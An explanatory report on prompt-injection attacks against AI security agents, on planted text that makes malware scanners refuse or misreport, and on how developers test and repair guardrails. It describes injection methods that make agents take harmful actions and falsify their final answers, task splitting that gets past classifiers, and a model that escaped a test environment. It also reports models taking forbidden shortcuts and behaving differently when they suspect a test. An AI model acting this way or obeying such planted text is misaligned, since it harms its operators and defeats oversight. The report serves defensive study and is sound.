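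A prompt injection crosses the context boundary on the way in. If it works, it usually crosses the execution boundary on the way out.

Security agents often read text that an adversary may have written, whereas many office assistants work mostly with material from colleagues and customers, who are rarely hostile. A penetration-testing agent reads pages, error messages and service banners (the text a server sends to identify itself) from the system it is attacking. An agent that investigates break-ins reads logs, which an intruder can write to by typing into a login form, and an agent that analyzes malware reads files written entirely by the adversary. T Y and Nath therefore treat the target itself as an untrusted source, and they consider attacks through such material the most realistic threat to agents in use.

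The damage can also outlast the session. If the agent saves planted text in its long-term memory, the text may influence later jobs on other systems. In a framework with several agents, one that has read a hostile page may pass the instructions to a second, which may trust them more because they come from another agent.

T Y and Nath rated 15 of the 20 frameworks as highly exposed to this kind of attack and the other five as moderately exposed. They based the ratings on published designs without running any attacks, so the ratings show where weaknesses probably lie but not how often an attack would succeed.

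### Why refusal training helps little

Refusal training can help if the planted text asks for something plainly criminal. An attacker can usually avoid such requests, because a security agent's ordinary work already includes most of what an attacker would want it to do. T Y and Nath call this problem "policy proximity" because the authorised and unauthorised commands may be almost identical, sometimes differing only in the address.

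In the CAI demonstration, the agent had instructions to exploit any flaw it found, and the planted command looked like one. Refusing to run such commands would have made the agent safer but useless for the job.

The planted action may also be harmless in itself, like leaving one folder out of a report. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine administrative jobs, but together amount to a ransomware attack. As with request splitting, a model has little reason to refuse any single step.

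### Early tests on security agents and coding tools

In a study published in August 2025, Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning tried 14 variants of the attack on CAI, ten times each. Of the 140 attempts, 128 succeeded (91.4%), and the least reliable variant worked seven times out of ten.

They then added defences, including filters and limits on what the agent could write to disk, and all 140 attempts failed. This result is much weaker than it looks, because the company that makes CAI was testing its own defences against the attacks it had designed them to stop. Even if future attacks came from the same mixture, 140 failures would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2%, and an attacker who knew about the filters would try something else. The study also covered only one framework, so its conclusion that current security agents in general are unsafe without such defences goes beyond its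 data.

In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in coding tools, which also run commands. They planted 314 different instructions in configuration files of a kind that programmers often download from strangers. They also switched on automatic approval of commands, as many programmers do. GitHub Copilot and Cursor carried out the planted instructions in 41% to 84% of cases, depending on the tool and the model.

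Both studies used models that are now old.

### The public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test. The security company Gray Swan AI ran a competition with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. Each scenario gave an agent an ordinary task, such as checking email or reviewing code, and let the attacker write part of what the agent read.

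In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and then gave the user a final answer that hid it. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3.2% of attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model, with an attack success rate of 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least, at 8.5%. Attacks succeeded less often against agents that worked on code (2.5%) than against those that used other tools (4.8%).

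Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta helped design the scenarios, and their employees co-wrote the paper, but no Google employees did. Their involvement is unlikely to have affected the ranking, because the organisers hid the models' names from participants.

Dziemian and colleagues regard the rates as an upper bound for a single attack, because participants could see the agent's previous work and knew which action to aim for, whereas a real attacker would often have to guess. But the rates also include every failed draft, even those by beginners, so a skilled attacker who tested a text before planting it could do better.

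The researchers later replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. With only small changes, one template succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker whose attack works on a strong model may therefore not need to know which model a company uses.

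### From one page to two hundred

A security agent may read hundreds of hostile pages, so even a 0.5% success rate per page can put it at high risk. If each page has an independent chance *p* of hijacking the agent, the chance that at least one of *n* pages does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.5% and *n* = 200, this is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Hostile pages | 0.5% chance per page | 0.05% chance per page |
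|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 1% |
| 200 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 39% |

*Chance that at least one page hijacks the agent, if the pages are independent.*

To keep the risk over 200 pages below 5%, the chance per page would have to be under about 0.026%, or one in 3,900.

The pages may not be independent. If the attacker puts the same text on all of them and the model reliably ignores it, the 200th page is no more dangerous than the first. But an attacker who owns the whole website can put different text on every page. An ordinary assistant would rarely come across 200 hostile pages in a row, whereas a penetration-testing agent could find them all on one server. The chance of a successful injection also depends on the task, since nobody succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 24 of the competition's 37 main scenarios.

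### Automated attackers

By the autumn of 2026, old attacks had almost entirely stopped working on the best models. Kurakin and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of the attacks collected in Gray Swan's arena worked on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They then showed that new attacks written for the model being attacked still worked.

The Google DeepMind researchers used 16 agents that shared notes as they looked for a text that would hijack the target. They built 100 scenarios in which the attacker's goal was harmless and unrelated to the user's task. In one, the attacker tried to get an agent booking a tutoring session to record somebody's blood pressure. The researchers chose harmless goals so that a model could pass only by recognising that the instruction did not come from the user, rather than by recognising danger.

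| Target | Resisted 150 tries | Resisted 320 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1% | 1% |

*Share of scenarios in which no attack succeeded, with Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, from Kurakin and colleagues.*

If every try had the same independent chance of success, resistance of 87% after 150 tries would imply about 74% after 320. The actual figure was 66%, which suggests that the attacking agents improved with repeated tries. Chance could explain some of the difference, since the test had only 100 scenarios.

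The results depended heavily on the attacker's strength. In the main comparison, three Gemini Flash models failed to hijack Gemini 4 Argon even once in 150 tries per scenario. When Argon attacked itself, it succeeded in 13% of scenarios. A test result therefore goes out of date when a stronger model becomes available to attackers, even if the tested agent hasn't changed.

These percentages do not estimate real risk, because the attackers got a score after every try showing how close they had come, and the researchers had turned off Google's external defences. A real attacker cannot watch somebody else's agent, but can test attacks on the same public model and plant only the text that works. Most of the targets were Google models, and the comparison included no Claude or GPT model, so Argon's first place does not show that it is the most resistant model available.

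In a separate test with the outside defences on, attacks on Gemini 3.6 Flash succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries. An existing public attack tool succeeded in only two. The scenarios were different and the attacker was a weaker model than in the earlier test, so the results don't show how much the outside defences helped.

### Planted text that makes a scanner refuse

A malware writer can escape detection without taking control of the scanner, as long as the scanner stops before it reaches the malicious code.

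Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, describes a version of the Shai-Hulud worm, which hides in packages of JavaScript code. The worm's file opened with text that resembled secret documents about weapons and was unrelated to what the program did. The text was meant to trigger the guardrails of any model that read it, so that they would block the analysis.

Cohen, a researcher at the software security company JFrog, gave the file to several models. Claude's guardrails blocked the analysis in every setting he tried. Gemini's blocked it through the API but not in the chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local Qwen model read the whole file and reported both the malware and the planted text.

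In the blocked cases, the model had often begun to describe the suspicious code before the guardrail deleted its answer. The model could have caught the malware, but the guardrail's false positive led to a missed detection. If a company's software records "no answer" as "nothing found", it will then install the package.

Cohen tested only one file, and JFrog sells tools that find malicious packages, but other reports are consistent with the result. Tom's Hardware mentions a user who asked Fable to scan malware of this kind and was notified that the chat had been paused. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, quotes an analysis according to which the planted text can disrupt a system that sends files straight to a model but does not stop ordinary scanners, which look for known patterns and suspicious behaviour.

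*Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) found evidence against the trick. It tested Claude Opus 4.6 on code with various kinds of inert planted text, including text about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In all seven tests, the model dismissed the text as dead code or prompt injection. But it refused all three times when the file contained readable functions that worked like real malware.

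The two results may differ because Cohen mostly observed blocks by outer systems, while the other tests measured the model's own decisions. Refusals triggered by working malware are arguably the bigger problem for defenders, since real malware contains the functions that trigger them whether or not its author wants to provoke a refusal.

Planted warnings can also stop other kinds of work. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) found that false warnings in untrusted material led agents to withhold legitimate actions, and that telling agents to be cautious could make this worse. The tests used invented tasks, and the effect varied widely between models. An attacker might use such a warning to keep an agent from closing a stolen account or installing a patch.

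### Planted text that makes a scanner misreport

In 2025 Check Point Research described malware containing a crude instruction that told any AI model analysing it to report finding nothing. The models that researchers tested recognised the instruction and ignored it.

Malware can mislead a language model more effectively with a false explanation than with a direct order. In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) added text to malware that made it look like part of a legitimate security product, without changing what the program did. Security products also monitor the keyboard and other programs, so the text gave an innocent reason for the suspicious behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified 35 of the 50 original samples as malicious, but called 30 of those 35 benign once the text was added. Direct orders to call the samples benign changed none of its verdicts.

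GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 mostly kept their verdicts but lowered the malware's severity rating or their stated confidence. This could still help an attacker, because busy security teams handle the most severe alerts first.

The cover story contained no instructions, so a model that perfectly separated instructions from data could still be misled by it. The model did its assigned job but accepted a false claim in the evidence. Choi and colleagues therefore recommend that the system check such claims independently, for example by verifying who made the file. Just telling Gemini to be sceptical cut wrong verdicts to 15 out of 35.

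Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) tested a simpler deception, in which comments in a script assure AI reviewers that the code is harmless. After finding a script filled with such comments, Cloudflare added similar ones to 100 malicious scripts and showed them to seven models, in 18,400 trials. The models detected 67.3% of the original scripts, but only 53.3% when the comments made up less than 1% of the file. When comments made up more than a quarter of the file, detection rose to about 98%, presumably because so many of them looked suspicious.

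The drop to 53.3% probably has more to do with file size than with the comments. A few comments make up less than 1% of a file only if the file is large, and the models detected just 17.6% of malicious scripts over 3 MB even with no comments added. Across all seven models, average detection fell only from 68% without comments to 67% with 20 false comments per script, though one of the cheaper models fell from 90% to 67%.

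Some of the leading models failed in a different way when given 1,000 comments. They responded with garbled text or refusals, which an automated system might not recognise as a reason to block the script.

Cohen advises companies never to count a model's refusal to analyze a file as a pass, and to send the file to an ordinary scanner, an isolated test machine or a person instead. A file that tries to manipulate the model reading it is suspicious for that reason alone. Companies should treat garbled answers the same way as refusals, but this cannot catch a malicious file that the model confidently reports as safe.

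### Training models to resist

Developers can train a model on examples of injections so that it learns to ignore them. Results from Kurakin and colleagues show that models can become much more resistant, although Gemini 4 Argon differs from the Flash models in more than its training.

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection may consist mostly of one attack with small variations, and a model can learn to recognise that attack without learning to treat its source as untrusted. The competition had some of this repetition, since 63 of its successful attacks in the benchmark were built from the template that worked in 21 scenarios.

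Training can also go too far, because an agent that has learned to stop whenever it sees a warning is easier to stop with a false warning.

### Filtering what the agent reads

A filter scans a page or file for injections before the model sees it. Suppose each page has a 0.5% chance of a successful attack. A filter that caught 90% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed would reduce that chance to 0.05%. Over 200 independent pages, the risk of at least one successful attack would fall from 63% to about 10%.

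However, attackers can look for the remaining 10%. Kurakin and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which attackers got past twelve published defences by adapting their texts, raising their success rate from almost zero to over 90%. Filters are also a particular problem in security work because exploit code, malware and attack logs are full of commands and deceptive messages. A strict filter would remove much of what the agent needs to examine.

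Cloudflare recommends deleting comments from code and replacing variable names with neutral ones before a model reviews it. This takes little effort and removes reassurances addressed to the model. It would not have removed the cover story that Choi and colleagues used, because that was in the compiled program's data. Reviewers also sometimes need the comments to understand what the code should do.

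### Separating instructions from data

Labels such as those in CAI rely on the model to keep instructions and data apart. A stronger design enforces that separation in the surrounding software. One model sees only the user's request and plans the work, while another reads the untrusted material but has no tools. The software passes the second model's findings to the first in a restricted form, so a planted instruction never reaches the model that can act on it. Kurakin and colleagues cite CaMeL and FIDES as systems that apply conventional security principles to agents. Dziemian and colleagues also call for designs that keep untrusted text from controlling what an agent does.

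This suits tasks with a predictable plan, such as summarising a set of reports. It is harder to apply to a penetration test, because the tester chooses each step based on what the target reveals. If the software passes on only a few fixed facts, the agent may miss an unusual detail that leads to a flaw, but passing on free text can let the planted instructions reach the agent.

The software can also check where a claim came from before the agent acts on it. In the tests for *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, these checks helped agents finish more legitimate work, but they had limits when evidence of a claim's origin was forged.

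### Limiting permissions

Limiting an agent's permissions reduces the damage it can cause if somebody hijacks it. An agent that only reads logs doesn't need to send files to the internet, and one that tests a single server doesn't need passwords for any others. These limits work even when the model is completely deceived by an injected prompt, so they are more dependable than defences that rely on the model's judgement.

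Developers cannot remove the permissions that a security agent's job requires. A penetration-testing agent has to run exploits and send unusual traffic to its target, and an attacker who controls the target can collect whatever the agent sends there. Developers also train agents to stay within authorised targets, but a limit enforced by the network applies even when the agent tries to go beyond them.

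T Y and Nath found that none of the 20 frameworks adequately handled ambiguous commands before running them. They want future systems to check what a command would do and whether the operator has authorised it, instead of only checking whether its text looks dangerous.

### Isolated environments

Running the agent inside a container or virtual machine keeps it away from the operator's files if it is hijacked. CAI offers containers that reset after every session, which would also remove anything an attacker had installed in them.

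Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning acknowledge that an attacker who knows of a flaw in the container software could escape the container. Models may be able to find such flaws themselves, since the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 first escaped a test environment.

Isolation also does not protect what the operator puts inside the container. The agent needs a network connection and often passwords or keys, and a hijacked agent can misuse them without escaping. Isolation does not protect the agent's report either. If planted text causes the agent to leave out a vulnerability, the operator still receives the false report through the normal channel.

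### Human approval

A person can review each command before it runs. PentestGPT, one of the older frameworks in the survey by T Y and Nath, works this way. Of the nine single-agent frameworks, five have human oversight and four have none.

Liu and colleagues note that people find constant approval requests tiresome and often turn them off. They also cite flaws in coding tools that let planted commands run before the approval window appeared. A hijacked agent can sometimes also avoid asking for approval by writing the harmful command into a script that somebody will run later.

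Reviewing the work afterwards is no easier. Dziemian and colleagues argue that the logs are too long and complex for people to check properly, so most users rely on the agent's final answer. In most of their scenarios, successful attacks had falsified that answer. Sandle (2026), in *AI security tools can be manipulated into running malware, researchers warn*, writes that it is unresolved whether AI can defend a system if it cannot tell which instructions to trust.

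A human reviewer may also struggle to spot a planted command, because it can look exactly like one the agent needs for its job. Approval is more useful if the operator reserves it for a few serious steps, such as sending data out or contacting a new address, and if each request shows what prompted the step. A tester who sees that the command came from the target's own web page has good reason to reject it.

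## How developers test guardrails before and after release

Developers test guardrails by attacking them and by checking how much harmless work they block. Anthropic expected Fable 5's classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, though it did not expect them to be perfect. Its testers looked for universal jailbreaks and task-specific ones, which get the model to complete a single offensive task.

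Most of the testers used the same set of tasks, which included exploiting a known flaw, writing ransomware and taking over a target machine. Anthropic chose tasks that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would be due to the guardrails rather than a lack of skill. But an attacker could often have got the same result from Opus 4.6, which has no cybersecurity classifiers to block the work, so a success shows little about how much Fable would help an attacker.

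### Fixed sets of requests

The simplest test sends a system a fixed list of harmful and harmless requests and counts its errors. The security news site SC Media reported that Fable 5's safeguards blocked every offensive task in Anthropic's tests when nobody tried to evade them.

A model may complete few harmful requests because its guardrails work or because it lacks the skill, so a good test also runs it with the guardrails relaxed. OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra, which completed far more exploit requests with safeguards relaxed for approved defenders than with its ordinary safeguards, so it clearly had the skill.

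Fixed sets of test prompts are cheap to run and easy to repeat, but they become less useful as guardrails improve. Fable 5.1's classifiers caught essentially everything in Anthropic's main set of harmful security requests, so developers can no longer use that set to tell whether a later version is better. Developers also revise their sets, which makes results from different dates harder to compare. On a broader set covering 16 policy areas, Fable 5 in the Claude app gave a harmless response to 98.51% of harmful prompts in June and 99.54% in Anthropic's September report. Anthropic attributes such shifts, in this case an apparent two-thirds drop in the share of harmful replies, to routine updates of the test.

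The main weakness of a fixed list is that real attackers change their requests when they fail. Testers can partly make up for this by adding known jailbreaks. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful security requests when an outside partner tried 30 public jailbreaks on it. But *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reported that 11 jailbreaks already known to the security group 0DIN worked on Fable 5 on its first day. 0DIN also counted 91 that worked on Opus 4.8 and 130 that worked on Opus 4.7.

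Both results can be right, because the testers used different collections of jailbreaks and may have had different standards for success. The suspension of Fable 5 also cut 0DIN's testing short, so Hall treats 11 as a minimum.

### Automated attackers

Anthropic tests guardrails with an automated attacker that adjusts its requests after every block. The attacker is a version of Opus 4.7 without safety training, and it gets up to 400 turns with the target model to complete one task. After a block, it can rewind the conversation to an earlier point and try another approach, which lets it work out how to split the task into parts. In the version of the test described in September, a program checks whether the attacker reached the goal, such as encrypting the files in a test folder.

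The attacker completed 5.4% of the tasks with Fable 5, compared with 56.6% with Opus 4.8 and about 73% with Opus 4.7. Anthropic described the tasks as mostly simple and said it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic ones.

The 5.4% is the success rate for a whole session of up to 400 turns, not the chance that a single harmful request gets through. It also leaves out the effect of monitoring, since the attacking model could be blocked any number of times without losing its account, whereas a provider might suspend a real user who was blocked repeatedly. On the other hand, a human expert may think of a method that the attacking model never tries.

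Developers also have to update these tests. Before testing Fable 5.1, Anthropic removed two tasks that had stopped working, added seven, and upgraded the grader that checks for cheating by the attacker. It also added an alarm for attackers that escape the test environment. Anthropic then reran the test eight times each on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 and found them about equally robust. The new scores are not comparable with June's 5.4% because the tasks changed.

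Gray Swan ran its own automated attacker, Shade, against Fable 5.1. In 24 scenarios, each with a file containing a known flaw, Shade got the model to identify vulnerabilities and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them. Anthropic's policy allows both, and Shade never got a working exploit. Shade also questioned the model in conversation and got useful answers to two of 100 dual-use questions and none of 100 harmful ones.

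Attacks can often work on one subject even when their overall success rate is low. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes testing Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Three other models rechecked every apparent success by majority vote. Both targets resisted most attacks, but the study concludes that the remaining weaknesses are larger than the overall figures suggest.

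### Expert red teams

Human experts can spend days on one idea and build software around it. For the June release, most of Anthropic's contractors tested their attacks on Opus 4.8, which had safeguards very similar to Fable 5's.

Trajectory Labs found one strategy that got this system to exploit a flaw in Firefox. The testers had developed it against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. They also got past the safeguards on several simpler tasks, but those methods didn't work on other tasks. They spent about five more days on a published jailbreaking technique, which got some answers to single questions and made limited progress with agents but didn't produce a universal jailbreak.

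Two other companies, 10a Labs and ALICE, completed none of their tasks. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get ransomware. ALICE found that the classifiers blocked borderline dual-use requests inconsistently.

The result of a red-team exercise depends heavily on what counts as a break. In September, Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate breaks of Fable 5.1. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and excluded one because the model had found and patched a flaw, which its policy permits. It kept the other ten, in which testers had split the task into requests that the policy also allows. Only four of those ten sessions ended in a working exploit, and none did without a weaker model's help.

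The strictest definition suits claims about Fable's own output. A company that wants to know what an attacker could achieve should count the four, then check whether the weaker model could have done the same without Fable. Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce comparable results unaided, but this is not a measured result.

Red teams can also report how much effort a jailbreak took. FAR.AI did this by estimating what it would cost an attacker to get reliable help from each model. A cost estimate is easier to interpret than the percentage of prompts that get past a guardrail, but it applies only to attackers about as skilled as the testers.

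### Government testers

Government testers can combine this kind of expertise with information that outsiders rarely get. In 2025, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested several successive versions of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers before the company released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The company could use their findings to change the classifiers before launch.

AISI made more progress against Fable 5 than the bounty hunters. Within a few hours of getting access to the final safeguards, its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws. In about two more days, they extended it to agents, which sometimes carried out several malicious steps in a row. They could not reliably get an agent to complete a long task, and were still working on this when Anthropic released the model.

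This was partial progress towards a universal jailbreak. The method worked across several kinds of question, but it would have been unreliable for an attacker who needed to complete an intrusion. AISI cautioned that these were interim results and that the time its testers took does not measure how robust Fable 5 is compared with other models. The testers had spent much of that time adapting their methods to long agent tasks.

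Anthropic published AISI's findings in AISI's own words, including those that were awkward for Anthropic. But the developer decides who gets access before release. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before release, even though Anthropic had promised after the June dispute to cooperate more closely with the US government on such tests. AISI could still find problems later, but not in time to change the safeguards before launch. AISI did test a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2.

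### Public bounties

A bounty pays people for the jailbreaks they find, which brings in many more attackers than a developer could hire. Before the June release, Gray Swan and Anthropic ran a public competition and a private one. Participants could write the system prompt and use other models as tools, but the target model had to do all the key intellectual work.

| Competition | Target | Attempts | Universal jailbreaks | Task-specific jailbreaks |
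|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 | 0 | 2 |
| Private | Fable 5 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |

*Bounty results up to early June 2026, from Anthropic.*

The 100,000 attempts targeted the public system, not Fable 5 itself. That system used the same classifier as Fable 5, but its probe had to read a different model's activations. Both successes were on simpler, more dual-use tasks and needed methods tailored to those tasks.

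Anthropic estimates that the public attempts took roughly 1,000 hours in total, or about 36 seconds each, so most were presumably quick variations on an earlier attempt. A thousand hours is only about 25 working weeks, and Trajectory Labs needed one working week just to adapt a jailbreak it already had.

The rules also made attacks harder. Participants couldn't run highly automated attacks because they had no API access, and they couldn't rewind after a block. Identity checks and a short schedule kept the number of private attempts low. Anthropic has since continued the private competition as paid hourly work, partly because participants who never succeed lose interest.

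After the dispute, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. The programme covers the released product and has no closing date, so the reports can reveal methods that nobody thought of before launch. The company can't calculate a success rate from them, because people rarely report failed attempts.

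Two months after the programme opened, Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5. Critical is the top level of Anthropic's severity scale, so the statement does not rule out a high-severity jailbreak.

Developers also need to check public claims of jailbreaks. Kovacs, an editor at SecurityWeek, reported on a researcher's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that some of the outputs came from another source and that Fable's own answers contained only general information that was already public. This kind of mix-up is easy to make because when Fable's guardrails block a request, Opus 4.8 may answer it as a fallback.

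### How to read a zero

A test with no successful attacks does not show that the success rate is zero. Suppose each try has the same independent chance *p* of success. The chance that *n* tries all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with *n* failures, set this equal to 5% and solve for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If 1,000 attempts all fail, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is about 0.3%. If the rate were any higher, 1,000 failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. The approximation 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of attempts, is known as the rule of three.

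If the success rate were as high as that 0.3% bound, an attacker who made another 1,000 tries would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

| Failed tries in the test | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of a success in 1,000 more tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 95% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 78% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 26% |

*Upper bounds after a test with no successes, if all tries are independent.*

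Shade failed on 100 harmful questions, but its success rate on questions of that kind could therefore still be as high as 3%. The private bounty's 2,000 failed attempts would give an upper limit of 0.15% only if the attempts were independent, which they almost certainly weren't.

People who attack a model repeat the same ideas. If the 2,000 submissions had contained only 20 different ideas, each tried 100 times with small changes, the test would have been closer to 20 independent tries than to 2,000. After 20 failed tries, the upper bound on the success rate is about 14%, and that rate is for new ideas rather than individual prompts.

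Attackers also learn, so their chance of success may be higher on the thousandth try than on the first. In the prompt injection tests by Kurakin and colleagues, agents that kept attacking succeeded more often than they would have if each try were independent. An attacker who succeeds can also reuse the method, and an average that includes the earlier failures no longer reflects that attacker's chance of success.

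For universal jailbreaks, the time it takes to find the first one is a more useful measure. If attackers found them at a steady rate, finding none in 1,000 hours would still be consistent with a rate of one every 330 hours or so. That is about eight working weeks for one person, or a few days for a small team working in parallel. AISI's testers were more skilled than the average participant and made partial progress toward one in less than three days. If one group of attackers finds none, that is only weak evidence that a more skilled group would also fail.

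### Both errors at the same threshold

A developer can improve the results of almost any attack test by blocking more requests, so the share of harmful requests caught means little without the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless requests blocked. Both rates have to come from the same system at the same setting. For example, a classifier might catch 99% of harmful requests and block 5% of harmless ones at a low threshold, but catch 90% and block 0.5% at a high threshold. Advertising 99% and 0.5% together would be misleading because neither threshold achieves both.

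Anthropic's September tests show why both errors matter. The safeguards on Sonnet 5, a smaller model, blocked less defensive coding than Fable 5.1's did, but they also missed more of the searches for vulnerabilities in compiled binaries that Anthropic wanted to block. Measuring only the blocked defensive coding would have made Sonnet 5's safeguards seem better.

Anthropic ran the broader tests on 16 policy areas without the outer classifiers, first with no product instructions and then with the instructions used in the Claude app. The results show how much these instructions can matter.

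| Model and setting | Harmful prompts that got a harmful reply | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, no instructions | 3.06% | 0.01% |
| Fable 5, Claude app | 0.46% | 0.59% |
| Fable 5.1, no instructions | 5.33% | 0% |
| Fable 5.1, Claude app | 0.47% | 0.34% |

*Error rates from Anthropic's September tests.*

The app's instructions cut Fable 5.1's harmful replies by more than 90% but also introduced some mistaken refusals. Its lowest rate of harmful replies (0.47%) was with these instructions and its lowest rate of mistaken refusals (0%) was without them, so no user gets both. In the app, Fable 5.1 gave harmful replies about as often as the other version but refused fewer harmless prompts, which is good evidence of an improvement.

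FORTRESS, a benchmark that Scale AI published in 2025, pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones on similar subjects and scores each model on two errors: answering harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones. Its subjects are weapons, political violence and crime in general, so a developer of cybersecurity guardrails would still need pairs drawn from security work. The website tests by Jones and colleagues also covered both errors, although their harmful and harmless tasks differed in more than their targets.

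The rule of three applies to harmless requests too. A system that blocks none of 1,000 harmless requests could still have a false positive rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 false blocks per million harmless requests. Developers need tens of thousands of harmless examples to measure the rates they now claim. Many of those examples should resemble attacks, because a classifier that allows 50,000 cooking questions may still block a request for a routine patch.

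### Models that suspect a test

A guardrail test is useful only if the model behaves much the same way in the test as it does with real users. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warns that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This figure alone does not show that the test results were wrong, because the model may have considered the possibility without acting on it.

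Anthropic examined whether Mythos 5.2's suspicion that it was being tested affected its choices. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of its behaviour, and a judge scored how strongly the suspicion influenced what it did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that suspicion appeared to influence a real choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the change in behaviour, so readers can't correct the safety results for it.

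A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behaviour a lot. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 an artificial task in which it could take a forbidden shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The experiment also measured cheating rather than willingness to help an attacker.

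If refusals worked the same way, a test would make Fable 5.2 look safer than it is in use. A test could also make a security agent look more dangerous than it would be on a site it recognised as genuine. An agent that takes its target for a harmless copy has good reason to attack it, and the agents studied by Jones and colleagues were easily fooled about whether a website was real.

A separate classifier that reads only the text has an advantage as an outer layer because it does not depend on whether the main model treats a request as a likely test. It can still perform better in tests than in use if the test requests resemble its training examples. A probe's results are more likely to differ between tests and use, because it reads the main model's activations, which may change when that model treats a request as a likely test.

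Developers can reduce the problem of models recognising tests by using recorded work from real users, as Anthropic did for defensive coding. They can also run the same task with and without a sentence saying that it is a test, as peralice did, and report the difference. A small difference may just mean that the model had already recognised the test without that sentence.

### Repairing a guardrail

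When somebody reports a jailbreak, the developer first has to reproduce it. This requires the exact prompts, the model version and any software the attacker used. One failed attempt is not enough to dismiss a report, because a model can answer the same request differently each time.

The developer then trains the classifier or the model on the attack. If it trains on only one prompt, the system may learn to recognise that wording and miss the same trick in other words. Anthropic therefore uses automated attackers to generate more examples for its classifiers. It makes sense to keep some of the variations out of training, to test whether the system blocks examples it has not seen.

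Retesting has to cover both successful attacks and wrongly blocked requests. After Amazon's report, for example, testing only the jailbreak would have missed the extra programming requests that Anthropic's new classifier blocked. The developer should also rerun older attacks, in case the new training has weakened an earlier fix.

Even a good repair may only slow an attacker down. The jailbreak that Trajectory Labs used on Firefox worked against an early version of Fable 5's safeguards. After Anthropic changed them, the same testers needed five days to get it working again. Anthropic says it will update its defences quickly if a universal jailbreak of Fable becomes public. Those updates will prevent more harm if the company can find and fix each new version of the jailbreak faster than attackers can adapt the last one.

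## Verified access and staying within authorised targets

Even an improved classifier cannot identify who wrote a request. With verified access, the developer checks who users are and why they want the model, then relaxes the guardrails for those it approves. When OpenAI expanded its verified-access scheme in August 2026, many defenders faced high refusal rates from the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

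Checking users' identities can change the estimated odds that they are attackers far more than reading their requests can. Suppose one in 1,000 people seeking help with exploits is an attacker, and the checks admit 90% of the defenders but only 1% of the attackers. About one in 90,000 approved users would then be an attacker, and the developer could reasonably answer requests from approved users that it would block from unverified ones.

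### OpenAI's Daybreak tiers

OpenAI's programme is called Daybreak. Its Blue tier is for defensive work such as malware analysis and incident response, while Red also covers authorised attacks such as penetration tests. The newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, needs a separate approval on top of Red. OpenAI sets out the levels on a help page:

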